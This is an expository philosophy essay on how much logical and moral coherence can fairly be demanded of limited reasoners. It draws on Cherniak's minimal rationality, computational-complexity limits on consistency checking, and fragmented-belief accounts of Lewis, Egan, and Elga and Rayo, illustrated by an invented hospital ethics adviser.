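# Bounded and local coherence requirements for moral reasoners

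## What it means for a moral outlook to be coherent

A moral outlook is coherent to the extent that the attitudes in it fit together. Someone who believes that all killing is wrong and that last week's execution was right has attitudes that do not fit, whether or not the execution was right. Philosophers and economists have set out exact standards of fit for beliefs, degrees of confidence and preferences, but no human being fully meets them. People form moral opinions at different times and for different purposes, and nobody has time to check them all against each other. This raises the questions of how much coherence anyone can fairly demand of a limited reasoner, and whether a person might do well enough by being coherent within each part of life, such as medicine or budgeting, without being coherent across the whole.

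Being coherent is different from being right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) gives the example of Ravi, who believes that all taxes are illegitimate and that income taxes are legitimate. A left-liberal would want him to drop the first belief and an anarcho-capitalist the second, but both can see that the beliefs are inconsistent, and dropping either one would restore coherence. For the same reason, coherence does not make anyone good. A woman who believes that she ought to exterminate humanity would become more coherent either by intending to do it or by giving up the belief.

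### Beliefs, credences, preferences and obligations

A set of beliefs is consistent if all its members could be true together. Suppose a nurse believes that lying to a patient is always wrong, that telling a dying patient he looks well is a lie, and that she did nothing wrong this morning when she told a dying patient he looked well. Any two of these beliefs could be true together, but not all three, so comparing them two at a time would not reveal the inconsistency.

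Deductive closure is a stronger demand, which requires a person to believe everything her beliefs imply. If the nurse remembers what she said this morning but has never asked herself whether it was wrong, her beliefs are consistent but not closed. Taken literally, the demand is absurd because every belief has infinitely many trivial consequences, and the philosopher Gilbert Harman saw nothing irrational in keeping them from cluttering one's mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a milder version, on which people are at fault only for failing to believe consequences that they attend to or care about.

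Credences are degrees of confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1. They are coherent if they obey the axioms of probability: no credence is negative, a certain truth gets 1, and the credence that one of two incompatible claims is true equals the sum of the credences in each. So the credences in a statement and its denial must add up to 1. If a doctor is 0.6 confident that an unconscious patient feels pain and 0.41 confident that he does not, her credences add up to 1.01. Her evidence might be loose enough to allow either credence on its own, but the two together are incoherent.

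Preferences are coherent if they contain no cycles. A health official who would rather fund a hospice than a vaccine, a vaccine than a scanner, and a scanner than the hospice has no best option, since for each one there is another that she prefers. Standard economic theory also requires preferences to be complete, meaning that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* treats completeness as a mathematical convenience more than a principle of rationality, which seems fair. An official who cannot say whether a hospice is better than a vaccine, worse, or exactly as good has incomplete preferences, but they need not contain a cycle.

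The obligations a person accepts are coherent if she can meet them all together. A doctor who has promised two families that she will sit with each of their dying parents through the same night has incoherent obligations. Her beliefs may still be consistent, because "I ought to sit with Mr Shah" and "I ought to sit with Mrs Cole" do not logically contradict each other. Deriving a contradiction requires two further principles: aggregation, which is the step from "A is obligatory" and "B is obligatory" to "A and B together are obligatory", and the principle that nobody is obliged to do what she cannot do. Aggregation implies that the doctor ought to sit with both patients, but the second principle implies that this is false, because she cannot. Anyone who thinks both promises still bind her must reject one of the principles or accept the contradiction.

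### Why one contradiction looks fatal

Accepting a contradiction is a serious problem in classical logic, the logic of most textbooks. If someone accepts both a statement A and its negation, any other statement B follows from what they accept.

1. A is true, so "A or B" is true, because an "or" statement needs only one true half.
2. Not-A is true, so the true half of "A or B" cannot be A.
3. Therefore B is true.

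B can be any statement, even one unrelated to A, such as "nurses ought to poison the tea". Logicians use the name "explosion" for the result that a contradiction implies every statement. They usually credit the proof to the American logician C. I. Lewis, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996) traces it to William of Soissons in the twelfth century.

If a contradiction entails every claim (explosion) and a person is committed to everything her beliefs entail (deductive closure), then a single contradiction in her moral outlook commits her to every claim, including that every act is obligatory and that every act is forbidden. Her principles can then no longer guide her. Nor can inconsistent people be compared by their commitments, since a careful doctor with one buried contradiction and a fanatic with a thousand are both committed to everything. On this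 picture, it therefore makes no sense to ask how much inconsistency a person may be allowed.

People don't infer every possible conclusion from a contradiction in their moral beliefs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* retells Alan Weir's example of a political leader who believes that war is always wrong but must enter one to prevent deaths. If she concluded that she might as well bomb civilians because war is both wrong and necessary, no one would consider her reasoning logically rigorous.

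Harman replied that we can keep classical logic, because rules about what follows from what are not rules about what to believe. Pinder's summary in *A normative argument against explosion* is that a person whose beliefs imply an absurdity should revise one of those beliefs rather than accept the absurdity. This is right, and it means that someone with contradictory beliefs does not have to conclude, say, that her tea is poisoned. It helps less when she cannot tell which belief to drop, because she still has to decide what to do in the meantime, and for that she needs a way to draw sensible conclusions from beliefs she knows are inconsistent. A paraconsistent logic, which is any logic in which explosion fails, is one way to do this.

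### Global and local coherence

The standards so far require global coherence, which applies to everything that a person believes or prefers, taken together. Local coherence requires only that the attitudes within each limited part fit one another. The parts might be domains, meaning areas of subject matter or practice such as bedside care or budgeting, or fragments, meaning parts of a state of mind that guide a person in some conditions and not in others. Global coherence implies local coherence, since any part of a consistent set is consistent. The converse is false, since "A" and "not-A" are each consistent alone but inconsistent together.

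In at least one case, local consistency seems to be all that anyone should want. An author writes a book of 300 claims, believes every one, and admits in the preface that the book surely contains a mistake somewhere. Her beliefs cannot all be true, yet the admission is sensible, and dropping any particular claim would be arbitrary. Her credences are also coherent. If she is 99 per cent confident of each claim, and the claims are independent, the probability that all 300 are true is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 per cent. She should therefore be about 95 per cent confident that the book contains a mistake. Philosophers disagree over whether this "preface paradox" shows that inconsistent beliefs can be rational, but it at least shows that coherent credences can accompany inconsistent beliefs.

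Two bodies of belief that are each consistent can contradict each other only on a subject they share, where one implies a statement that the other rules out. A surgeon's views on anaesthetics, for example, can never contradict her views on Baroque music. The case for settling for local coherence is therefore strongest where domains share nothing, and difficulties start when they overlap.

### The hospital adviser

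Suppose a hospital's ethics adviser refuses to weigh a life against money when she is on the wards. If a treatment would save the patient, she advises the doctors to give it, and she thinks even asking about the price at that moment is a kind of betrayal. In budget meetings, she funds whatever saves the most lives per pound. The hospital has one fund of £1,000,000 for the year, which pays for everything in this table (the figures are invented).

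| Use of the money | Cost | Lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training nurses to insert lines cleanly | £200,000 | 10 | £20,000 |
| More dialysis machines | £300,000 | 6 | £50,000 |
| A night team for sepsis | £500,000 | 5 | £100,000 |
| One patient's treatment | £500,000 | 1 | £500,000 |

Each practice is consistent on its own. On the ward she ranks treatments by the patient's chance of survival, and in the meeting she ranks budgets by the number of lives they save. Because each ranking orders the options by a number, she can never rank A above B, B above C, and C above A.

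Both practices draw on the same fund. In the meeting she votes for the nurses, the machines and the sepsis team, which use up the money and save 21 lives. On the ward she advises the doctors to treat the patient, and the hospital then has to find £500,000 by cutting something else. Cutting the sepsis team loses the fewest lives, but still reduces the number saved to 17. The fund cannot cover both obligations she has accepted. If she states her principles without qualification, she also contradicts herself, holding both that cost is never a reason to withhold a life-saving treatment and that it sometimes is. She would face these conflicts even if her credences about every patient's chances were flawless.

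It is harder to say what has happened to her preferences, because a refusal to weigh a life against money can mean two things. She may rank the patient's life above any sum. In that case, on the ward she prefers the treatment to the sepsis team, and in the meeting she prefers the team to the treatment, which is the smallest possible cycle. Or she may have no ranking on the ward, so that her preferences there are incomplete, and in the meeting she fills the gap with an answer she would not give at the bedside.

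Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) tested a version of this case in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*. They told 228 people about Robert, a hospital manager who could spend $1,000,000 on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or on other hospital needs. On a seven-point scale, outrage at Robert averaged 5.41 if he kept the money for the hospital and 2.45 if he saved the boy. Outrage was also higher when he found the decision difficult and took a long time over it. But when Robert had one liver and two dying boys, people thought better of him for agonising. Participants seem to have objected to the act of weighing, but only when it set a life against money. One weakness is that the "other needs" were equipment and salaries, with no lives at stake, so participants never had to weigh one child against several strangers.

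Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) describes Robert, who has a fixed budget and a list of options, each with a price and a number of lives it would save. Yudkowsky argues that if no single price per life fits Robert's choices, he could save more people with the same money. The adviser's choices fit this pattern. She pays £500,000 to save one person and passes over five strangers who could be saved for £100,000 each, so moving the money would save four more lives. But the argument assumes an agent who wants to save as many lives as possible and counts them equally. The adviser wants that in the meeting. At the bedside she may want something else, such as never to abandon the person in front of her, and the arithmetic alone cannot show that she is wrong to want it.

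A hospital manager might blame the clash on administration and propose that the budget meeting decide what the hospital offers, while the ward gives each patient everything on offer. Real health systems work partly like this. NICE, which advises on the treatments that England's National Health Service should fund, now uses a standard threshold of £25,000 to £35,000 for each extra year of life in full health, and doctors then prescribe from what it approves. This division of labour helps, but it leaves some room for discretion at the bedside. *In the Literature* (2003) discusses a 1995 article by the physicians Peter Ubel and Robert Arnold, who define bedside rationing as withholding beneficial care that a physician was free to offer. They think doctors should do it to contain costs. Many doctors and ethicists reject it. *Physicians Thou Shalt Ration*, by Ubel, quotes one of them, Norman Levinsky,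 as requiring doctors to do whatever may help each patient "without regard to cost". The adviser, in effect, holds both sides of this dispute, one in each practice.

### A condition of having beliefs, or an ideal

Some philosophers would doubt that a person can believe both sides of a contradiction. Donald Davidson thought that having beliefs at all requires coherence. According to Henry Jackman's *Belief, Rationality and Psychophysical Laws*, Davidson held that an observer who attributes an obvious contradiction to someone has misinterpreted her. Gottlob Frege had made a related claim that the laws of logic prescribe how to think "if one is to think at all", a phrase quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normative Status of Logic*.

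Applied strictly, this would leave the adviser with no view about lives and money. That is hard to accept, because anyone who has worked with her can predict what she will recommend in either room. Having beliefs probably does require some coherence, since an observer could not interpret a person whose words and actions formed no pattern. But the requirement has to be weak enough for ordinary muddled people to meet. Christopher Cherniak tries to specify how weak in his theory of minimal rationality, which requires an agent to remove some of her inconsistencies but not all of them.

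Perfect coherence can then stand as an ideal of good reasoning, but trying to get closer to it is not always wise. The statistician Leonard Savage pointed out that a person betting on a remote digit of pi would have to calculate that digit to comply fully with the theory of probability, even if the calculation cost more than the prize. An ideal can be a correct measure of how well someone has reasoned even when pursuing it would be a poor use of their time.

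The adviser may already know that her principles clash. She still needs to know how much consistency is required of her, given her limited time and the other things she could do with it. She also needs to know what harm she risks by tolerating the remaining inconsistencies, because an agent with conflicting preferences may be open to a money pump, a series of choices that each look acceptable to the agent but together leave it worse off by its own standards. Another question is whether an agent that could remove its inconsistencies at will would choose to keep any of them. This matters less for the adviser than for an agent with more control over its own mind, such as an AI system able to rewrite itself.

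## Which inconsistencies a limited reasoner must remove

Christopher Cherniak developed his theory of minimal rationality to work out how rational a creature must be to have beliefs at all. In *Minimal Rationality*, Cherniak (1981) begins with a story in which Sherlock Holmes wants to find a hidden photograph. Watson throws a smoke bomb and shouts "fire", and Holmes watches the owner run to the hiding place. Holmes could predict this because he knew roughly what the owner wanted and believed. Cherniak asks what people must be like for such predictions to succeed as often as they do.

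Part of his answer is that anyone with beliefs would remove some, but not necessarily all, of the inconsistencies that arose among them. These inconsistencies may be open, such as "A" and "not-A", or hidden, such as "A", "if A then B" and "not-B". He argues for this claim by ruling out the two alternatives.

If there were no limit on inconsistency, a doctor who believes her patient is allergic to penicillin might also believe he is not, and nobody could say which belief she would act on. If all her beliefs were like this, knowing them would give an observer no reason to expect one action rather than another.

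Now suppose that having beliefs required removing every inconsistency. Cherniak has three objections:

- People do not apply this standard. Nobody who finds one contradiction in a colleague's opinions concludes that the colleague has no opinions.
- Anyone who adopted it would have to stop explaining human behaviour by beliefs, since no human being would qualify. Apart from creatures that were extremely cautious about forming beliefs, only those that found much of mathematics trivial could meet it.
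- A finite creature with ordinary desires would be irrational even to try to meet it, because it usually has better things to do with its time.

That leaves "some but not all". The argument rules out both extremes but says little about where between them the requirement lies. Its first half is also a little too quick, because an observer can predict an inconsistent person if the inconsistency has a pattern, as the hospital adviser's does. (Philosophers who divide belief into fragments would record this in an access table, a list of what guides a person in each condition.)

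Cherniak points out that Davidson asks for "a large degree" of consistency and then reasons as if he had shown that people need complete consistency, which is a common mistake. Davidson doubted that anything could convince us that a man preferred a to b, b to c and c to a at the same time, but Cherniak thinks that inconsistent preferences are often the best explanation of what people say and do.

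His objection about time matters most for moral reasoning because it concerns what a person should do, while the other two concern what an observer may say about that person.

### Feasible inferences and beliefs in mind

Cherniak uses psychology to make "some" more definite. A theory of feasible inferences describes which conclusions are easy and which are hard for a given kind of reasoner to draw. People can usually get from "if A then B" to "if not-B then not-A", but they have more trouble with statements that combine "all" and "some". There are other inferences they cannot make. When Cherniak wrote, mathematicians believed the usual axioms of arithmetic without knowing whether Goldbach's conjecture (every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) followed from them.

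In a companion article, *Feasible Inferences* (1981), Cherniak argues that an agent must be able to make some inferences, but no particular one. Evnine disagrees in *The Universality of Logic*, arguing that rationality requires certain logical abilities. On Cherniak's view, a manager who mocked a trainee in public on Tuesday can believe that bullying is wrong, and that such mockery is bullying, without seeing that he did wrong. Missing this easy inference does not show that he never held the principle.

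Beliefs that a person has in mind at the same time must meet a stricter standard than beliefs stored in memory. Cherniak gives the example of a trumpeter who is thinking both that his playing makes the landlord angry and that he is playing now. If he could not conclude that the landlord will be angry, something would be badly wrong. Someone who knew both facts but had never put them together would only be forgetful.

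Cherniak (1983), in *Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory*, gives a reason for this. According to the psychology he relies on, a person can hold only about six items in mind at a time, and her stored beliefs have almost no effect until she recalls them. She can therefore repair an inconsistency only while the beliefs involved are in mind together. If she were no better at repairing inconsistencies then than at other times, her beliefs would decay into chaos. He connects this with what the psychologist W. J. McGuire called the Socratic effect, in which just asking people to state related beliefs makes those beliefs more consistent.

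The adviser normally thinks of her two rules on different days, and as long as she does, her contradiction is the ordinary kind that comes from forgetfulness. If a colleague raises both rules with her in one conversation, she has to meet the stricter standard.

### What a reasoner ought to infer

So far the theory says what a person must do to count as having beliefs, but Cherniak has a separate thesis about what she ought to do. To be rational in practice, she must make all and only the sound inferences that are feasible for her and that seem useful given her beliefs and desires. This is stricter than the condition for having beliefs, since a person who forgets an obvious and useful step still has beliefs but has fallen short. It is also much weaker than deductive closure. Cherniak says that a person who tried to draw every conclusion she could might waste her whole life on it, and that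 her life would probably be short.

Harman similarly advises against cluttering the mind with trivialities. A nurse who believes that the ward is open has no reason to infer, and then remember, that either the ward is open or the moon is made of cheese. The advice also excuses her from searching her trivial beliefs for contradictions, because she would have to call them all to mind, but not from dealing with a contradiction about something that matters.

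Cherniak's thesis is about inferences, but it can be adapted to inconsistencies. A reasoner ought to remove every inconsistency that she can feasibly find and fix, if doing so seems worth the effort.

For moral beliefs, the rule should also count losses to other people. Cherniak measures usefulness by the reasoner's own desires, but a moral inconsistency often harms someone else. Suppose a judge believes both in mercy for first offenders and in making an example of thieves, and she sentences first-time thieves by whichever principle comes to mind that day. She may lose nothing by it and may not care, but the thieves lose a great deal, and their losses should count in deciding whether her inconsistency is worth removing.

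### What checking costs

The simplest way to test beliefs for consistency is with a truth table, which has one row for each combination of true and false among the basic statements that make up the beliefs. The beliefs are consistent if at least one row makes all of them true. Each extra statement doubles the number of rows, so n independent statements need 2^n rows. Three statements need 8 rows, and 20 need more than a million.

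Cherniak (1988), in *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science*, calculated how few statements make this impossible. He imagined a computer that checks each row of a truth table in the time light takes to cross a proton. If it had been running since the big bang, which he put at 20 billion years ago, it would have checked fewer than 2 × 10^41 rows. A table for 138 independent statements has more than 3 × 10^41 rows. On today's estimate of 13.8 billion years, the computer could not even have finished a table for 137 statements.

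The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* gives the figure as 140 beliefs, citing Cherniak's 1986 book, but describes the rows of the table as pairs of beliefs. 140 beliefs form only 9,730 pairs, which a person could check in four working days at ten seconds a pair. Checking pairs would still miss some inconsistencies. The nurse who lied to a dying patient, for example, has three beliefs that clash only when taken together.

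Truth tables are a slow way to check consistency, but other methods are often faster. Programs called SAT solvers search for a row that makes every statement true without writing out the whole table, and they often succeed on problems with many thousands of statements. Checking consistency is inherently slow only if even the best possible method is slow on the hardest cases.

Computer scientists have made this question precise. P is the class of problems that can be solved in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the problem's length n, such as n² or n³. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions can be checked that quickly. Testing for consistency in this simple logic is in NP, because it is easy to check that every belief is true in a given row. Cook showed in *The Complexity of Theorem-Proving Procedures* (1971) that every problem in NP reduces to testing whether a formula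 is true in every row. A set of beliefs is inconsistent exactly when the denial of their conjunction is true in every row. A fast general test for consistency would therefore give a fast method for every problem in NP, and P would equal NP.

Most experts doubt that P equals NP, but nobody has proved or disproved it. Until October 2026, many of them also accepted a stronger claim, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, a standard form of the consistency problem in which every condition mentions three statements or their negations. The hypothesis was that every method for 3-SAT needs 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, where n is the number of statements and c is a fixed number greater than zero. The work would then have to keep doubling as statements were added, though perhaps only with every tenth or hundredth one.

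OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis that month. As Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the new algorithm takes about 2^(n × log log n / √(log n)) steps, ignoring constants and smaller factors. The exponent grows with n but is a shrinking fraction of it. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) contains a separate refutation that one of the company's Claude models discovered. The proof-checking program Lean has verified both results.

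This will not help anyone check their beliefs faster. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, while the observable universe contains about 2^266 atoms. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the algorithm will ever beat existing solvers. He also notes that P versus NP is still open. It remained open after Anthropic and OpenAI proved an algebraic statement related to "P is not NP" later in November, a result that Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) discusses.

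The argument from computational difficulty can therefore no longer include the claim that checking consistency must take exponential time. One may still conjecture that no method is fast in every case. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) lists the usual reasons for this conjecture, starting with the fact that many people have looked for a fast method and failed. That reason looks weaker than it did, because they had also failed to find an algorithm like OpenAI's.

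Most moral principles are about all people or some acts, and truth tables cannot handle "all" and "some". The logic that can handle them is undecidable. Many particular cases are easy, but Alonzo Church proved in the 1930s that no algorithm, however long it runs, can determine for every set of premises and every conclusion whether the conclusion follows.

If the adviser wrote down 100 principles in simple logical form, a solver could probably check them for consistency in less than a second. But she cannot write down everything she believes, because she has too many beliefs to list and most come to mind only when something prompts them. These limits are enough to support Cherniak's case for tolerating some inconsistency, even if P equaled NP. They also give her some protection, since anyone who hopes to exploit a hidden inconsistency has to find it first.

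### One hundred principles and one mistake

Some inconsistencies are easy to find and still not worth removing. Suppose a woman accepts 100 moral principles and is 95 per cent confident of each. If the principles are independent, the probability that all of them are right is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6 per cent. She should expect about five to be wrong, and she sensibly believes that at least one is. This is the preface paradox applied to a moral code. Her 101 beliefs cannot all be true, but any 100 of them could be.

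She could restore consistency by giving up the belief that she has made a mistake. According to Cherniak's 1983 article, the philosopher Keith Lehrer recommended this because holding that belief guarantees inconsistency. But the belief is 99.4 per cent likely to be true, which makes it better supported than any of her principles.

Her other choice is to give up principles. Dropping one hardly helps, since the remaining 99 almost certainly include a mistake too. She would have to cut her list to 13 before it was more likely than not that every principle on it was right. That would make her consistent, but she would lose most of her moral knowledge, because about 83 of the 87 principles she gave up are probably true.

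Cherniak noticed that whether someone can reasonably admit that one of their beliefs is false depends on how many beliefs are in the set. It is absurd to say "A, and A is false", and hardly better to say "A, and B, and one of those is false". The probabilities are consistent with this, since if two principles are each 95 per cent likely to be right, the chance that at least one is wrong is just under 10 per cent, which is too low to justify saying that one is. Cherniak explains the effect of size by arguing that a large set of beliefs is probably inconsistent already, so one more inconsistency matters little. The high probability of a mistake somewhere in a large set is a better reason, because it justifies the admission even for someone whose principles are consistent with one another.

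The calculation depends on her principles being independent of one another. If she derived them all from a single theory, an error in one might mean errors in the others. In the extreme case, there would be a 95 per cent chance that all 100 were right and a 5 per cent chance that all were wrong, so she should not believe that she had made a mistake. Admitting to a mistake somewhere makes sense for a person who picked up her principles from many places, as most people do.

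She can live with this inconsistency if she is careful about how many principles she combines. She can rely on any one of them, or on three or four together. But an argument that depends on 14 is more likely than not to have a false premise, so she should distrust its conclusion even if each step looks sound.

### Is "some but not all" too vague?

Daniel Dennett objected to standards that require less than perfect rationality. He asked "what will guide our choice" of standard, since any particular cut-off would seem arbitrary.

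Cherniak replies that vague claims can be useful. A warning that an antique chair is fragile will stop someone from sitting on it even if nobody has measured how much weight it can bear, and measuring first would make the warning too late. He adds that psychology makes the standard less vague than it looks, because what we can expect of a person depends on which inferences are easy for her kind of mind and which beliefs she is likely to recall together. Failing to make an inference that would take longer than the universe will last is no evidence against her having beliefs.

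This is a good answer to Dennett's question of when we may treat something as having beliefs, but it doesn't help someone decide which of her own contradictions she may keep. She could follow the advice to "remove some but not all" by fixing her opinions about parking while keeping a contradiction that leads to deaths. The rule about what she ought to do is more useful. Under that rule, she has to judge whether she can find and fix the inconsistency and whether doing so is worth the effort. The second judgement is easy for the adviser, who has already found a contradiction that can lead to four deaths at a time.

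*Resource Bounded Agents* describes another view held by defenders of the ideal, that real people should approximate perfect reasoners as closely as they can. On this view, the better reasoner is the one who believes fewer inconsistent things. Counting inconsistencies is a poor measure, though, even if an adult who reflects on her opinions does seem more rational than a child who never does. It gives the parking contradiction the same weight as the fatal one, and it favors people with few convictions. For example, a man whose only moral belief is that he should keep his promises may be perfectly consistent without being a model of moral reasoning.

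Many theorists of bounded rationality prefer to assess how people inquire rather than whether their attitudes are coherent. The Brains Blog's *Inquiry under bounds* contrasts this approach with a "Standard Picture" on which rationality consists only of coherence. If the adviser spends an afternoon checking a dangerous prescription instead of reconciling her principles, she uses the time well even though her beliefs stay inconsistent.

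### What to put right first

Choosing what to think about next takes effort and carries risks, as other choices do. Kant thought it absurd to demand proof that an inquiry will be useful before starting it, since nobody can know until it is finished. Cherniak agrees that there are no guarantees, but people can often tell whether a question bears on what they are doing, and someone who chose questions at random would hardly count as an agent. A person also can't reason her way to every such choice, because she would first have to reason about whether to reason about it, and so on without end. She has to make some of these choices by habit or instinct.

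A person who always starts with obvious inconsistencies because they are easy to fix might never reach the serious ones. Suppose the adviser tells nurses that visiting hours apply to everybody, and then lets one family stay late because she likes them. She could sort this out in a quarter of an hour, and she should if someone points it out, but it is not worth searching for.

A limited reasoner has more reason to remove an inconsistency when it bears on a present choice. If a patient needs the £500,000 treatment tonight, the adviser has to give some answer, and she has both of her rules in mind, so the stricter standard applies. However, she may not have time to meet it. She can probably decide about this patient by morning, but she is unlikely to settle how a hospital should weigh lives against money, especially when she is tired and the family is waiting.

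This is a reason to deal with harmful inconsistencies before they become urgent. A rough way to rank them is to multiply the chance that a clash will arise by the harm it would do and by the chance that thinking about it will help, then divide by the hours required. Suppose such a treatment comes up every other year and leads to the loss of four lives each time, by the standard the adviser uses in budget meetings, or two lives a year on average. If ten hours of discussion with her colleagues had an even chance of producing a rule they could all follow, it would save one life a year on average, which is more good than most other uses of those ten hours would do.

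She should therefore settle tonight's case tonight, and use her next free hours to resolve the serious conflicts that are likely to recur. Small, obvious ones can wait until somebody mentions them. If she also believes that at least one of her principles is mistaken, her beliefs are inconsistent, but she can leave them that way until she has evidence about which principle is wrong.

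## Belief divided into fragments

The hospital adviser is inconsistent but predictable. Some philosophers would explain this by saying that she has two sets of beliefs, each consistent, and that her circumstances determine which one guides her.

The American philosopher David Lewis used himself as an example in *Logic for Equivocators* (1982). He had believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east-west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north-south, and that the two were roughly parallel. By "roughly" he meant within 20 degrees, so the three beliefs could not all be true. He said his beliefs had been in overlapping fragments. One contained the belief about the street, another the belief about the railway, and both contained the belief that the two were parallel, but no fragment contained all three. Once he put them together, he concluded that the street and the railway both ran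 northeast-southwest.

On Lewis's account, a person believes whatever is true according to at least one of her fragments. She can use all of classical logic within a fragment but does not combine premises from different fragments. Explosion then does no harm, because the fragment that contains "A" does not contain "not-A". The drawback is that she may believe two things without believing their conjunction.

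In his 1984 book *Inquiry*, Robert Stalnaker developed the idea that a person's beliefs can be divided into fragments. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, quote his remark that a person's actions may all be "guided by coherent conceptions of the way things are" even if no single conception guides them all.

Andy Egan argues in *Fragmented Models of Belief* that a single, inconsistent picture of Princeton would not explain how people like Lewis behave. Someone who steered by an impossible map might give up or choose directions at random. In Egan's version of the story, Lewis answers confidently when someone asks him which way is north. On the train he points along the tracks, and on Nassau Street he points at right angles to the street. Egan borrows Seth Yalcin's comparison of a person's beliefs to an atlas in which she consults different pages at different times.

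Fragments can also explain lapses that involve no contradiction. A friend of Egan's was watching a film when a thunderstorm cut off the power. The friend went upstairs to check email and only remembered after pressing the switch that the computer needed electricity too. Different fragments can guide different behavior at the same time. Egan adapts a case of Stalnaker's about a man who plays expert chess while sincerely giving his classmates terrible advice about their own games. A full description of his mind would have to specify which fragment guides his moves, which guides his advice, and when each does so.

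### When a divided mind does better

Egan argues that a divided mind can be better than a unified one for people who form some of their beliefs unreliably and cannot help it. Suppose a nurse cannot stop herself from believing that whichever patient complains loudest is the sickest. If her mind were unified, that belief would affect everything she did, including the doses she gave. It does less damage if it affects only whom she visits first, while a better-supported belief guides the doses. A unified mind with the right belief would be better still, but she cannot get rid of the wrong one.

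He suggests that dividing belief might also help with beliefs that nobody can live by. A student who becomes convinced in a philosophy class that there is no free will could hardly make decisions while keeping this in mind. She may do well to let it guide only what she argues in seminars.

Fragmentation can also protect a bad belief from a good one. A slaveholder could sincerely believe in human equality when he discussed politics, yet never think of it on his plantation, where it mattered most. Egan's argument supports isolating a belief only if that belief is less reliable than the ones it would otherwise affect. Someone with fragmented beliefs may judge this poorly, since she rarely compares them.

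### Why one set of credences is not enough

Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo have built a decision theory for divided minds. In their opening example, Professor Moriarty will set off a bomb unless John Watson solves a hard logic problem by noon. Only seconds are left, but Moriarty has accidentally left the answer on a note within Watson's reach, and Watson may obviously look at it.

Standard decision theory forbids Watson from looking at the note. It requires him to maximize expected utility, which is the average value of an option's possible results, weighted by his credences in them. It also requires his credences to obey the probability axioms, which give every logical truth a credence of 1. Watson would therefore already be certain of the answer, so looking at the note would take a little effort and gain him nothing.

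A natural repair is to let his credences break the axioms but still require him to get obvious things right. For example, he should not be more confident that it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny. Elga and Rayo say that a credence function q, which assigns a number to each sentence, respects an entailment from A to B if q(A) ≤ q(B). Under this proposal, q must respect every obvious entailment but need not respect the others.

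This turns out to be impossible. Take a proof with lines A₁, A₂, and so on up to Aₙ, in which each line obviously follows from the one before. If q respects every step, then

q(A₁) ≤ q(A₂) ≤ … ≤ q(Aₙ),

and so q(A₁) ≤ q(Aₙ). If the proof has 200 lines and Watson is 0.9 confident of the first, he must be at least 0.9 confident of the last, even if he has never seen the proof and could not have guessed the result. A single credence function that respects every obvious entailment has to respect many unobvious ones as well.

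### Access tables

Elga and Rayo escape this result by giving a person more than one credence function. (They allow that there may be other solutions, such as rules about how credences should change over time.) They describe two people who are trying to complete an English word that ends in "mt" and has four letters missing. Both know the word "dreamt" and can spell it, but only one of them thinks of it. An access table for the other person might begin like this:

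| Choice condition | Credence that "dreamt" is an English word with that spelling |
|---|---|
| Doing the puzzle, with "dreamt" in mind | High |
| Doing the puzzle, without "dreamt" in mind | Low |

Each row pairs a condition with a complete credence function that obeys the probability axioms. A person in condition c should maximize expected utility relative to P_c, the credence function in the row for c. If the table has only one row, this is the standard theory. What a person believes depends on the whole table, so a low number in one row does not mean that she doubts the claim. The struggling solver, for example, doesn't think that "dreamt" is not a word.

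Watson can obey the probability axioms in every row and still be ignorant of logic, because the credences in each row are about possible worlds, and he lacks information about which worlds make a given sentence true. In some possible worlds, the symbols in "S and W" have different meanings. If he has not ruled those worlds out, he can be unsure of a sentence that is in fact a logical truth.

A competent person should at least know how "and", "or" and "not" work in the sentences she is attending to. Elga and Rayo prove that this amounts to what they call local sentential coherence. Let P[A] be the credence that sentence A is true. A row is locally sententially coherent if it meets four conditions for all sentences A and B that the person is attending to in that row:

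- P[T] = 1, where T is a sentence that is trivially true.
- P[not-A] = 1 − P[A].
- P[A or B] = P[A] + P[B] − P[A and B].
- P[X] ≤ P[B] if X implies B, where X is either "A and B" or "B and A".

The table is locally sententially coherent if every row is. Global sentential coherence requires the same conditions to hold in every row for all sentences A, B and X, whether or not the person is attending to them, which amounts to logical omniscience. The local version avoids the problem of the 200-line proof because Watson must respect each step when he attends to it but need not have all the steps in mind in any one row.

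Even the local coherence requirement is demanding. Suppose someone about to draw a card is considering whether it will be an ace and whether it will be a heart. If her credences are 4/52 for an ace, 13/52 for a heart and 1/52 for the ace of hearts, then her credence in "an ace or a heart" must immediately be 16/52. Elga and Rayo, who credit the example to Sinan Dogramaci, accept it as a limitation of their simple model. Egan (2021), in *Comments on Elga and Rayo, "Fragmentation and Logical Omniscience"*, adds that everybody he knows would still fail to meet the requirement, and wonders whether a measure of degree would be more useful than a pass-or-fail test. It probably would for comparing ordinary people, since a test they all fail can't show which of them are more careful.

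Bjerring and Tang (2023) raise a deeper objection in *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience*, mainly against Stalnaker's strategy, which combines fragments with the idea that ignorance of logic is ignorance about sentences. Suppose that in one fragment a student knows that "A", "if A then B" and "if B then C" are all true. She also knows, in the same fragment, the general rule that whenever a sentence and a conditional beginning with it are true, the conditional's second half is true too. Then "B" is true in every possible world compatible with what she knows there, and so is "C". The same reasoning applies to a chain of any length, so she is omniscient about everything that follows from those premises by that rule.

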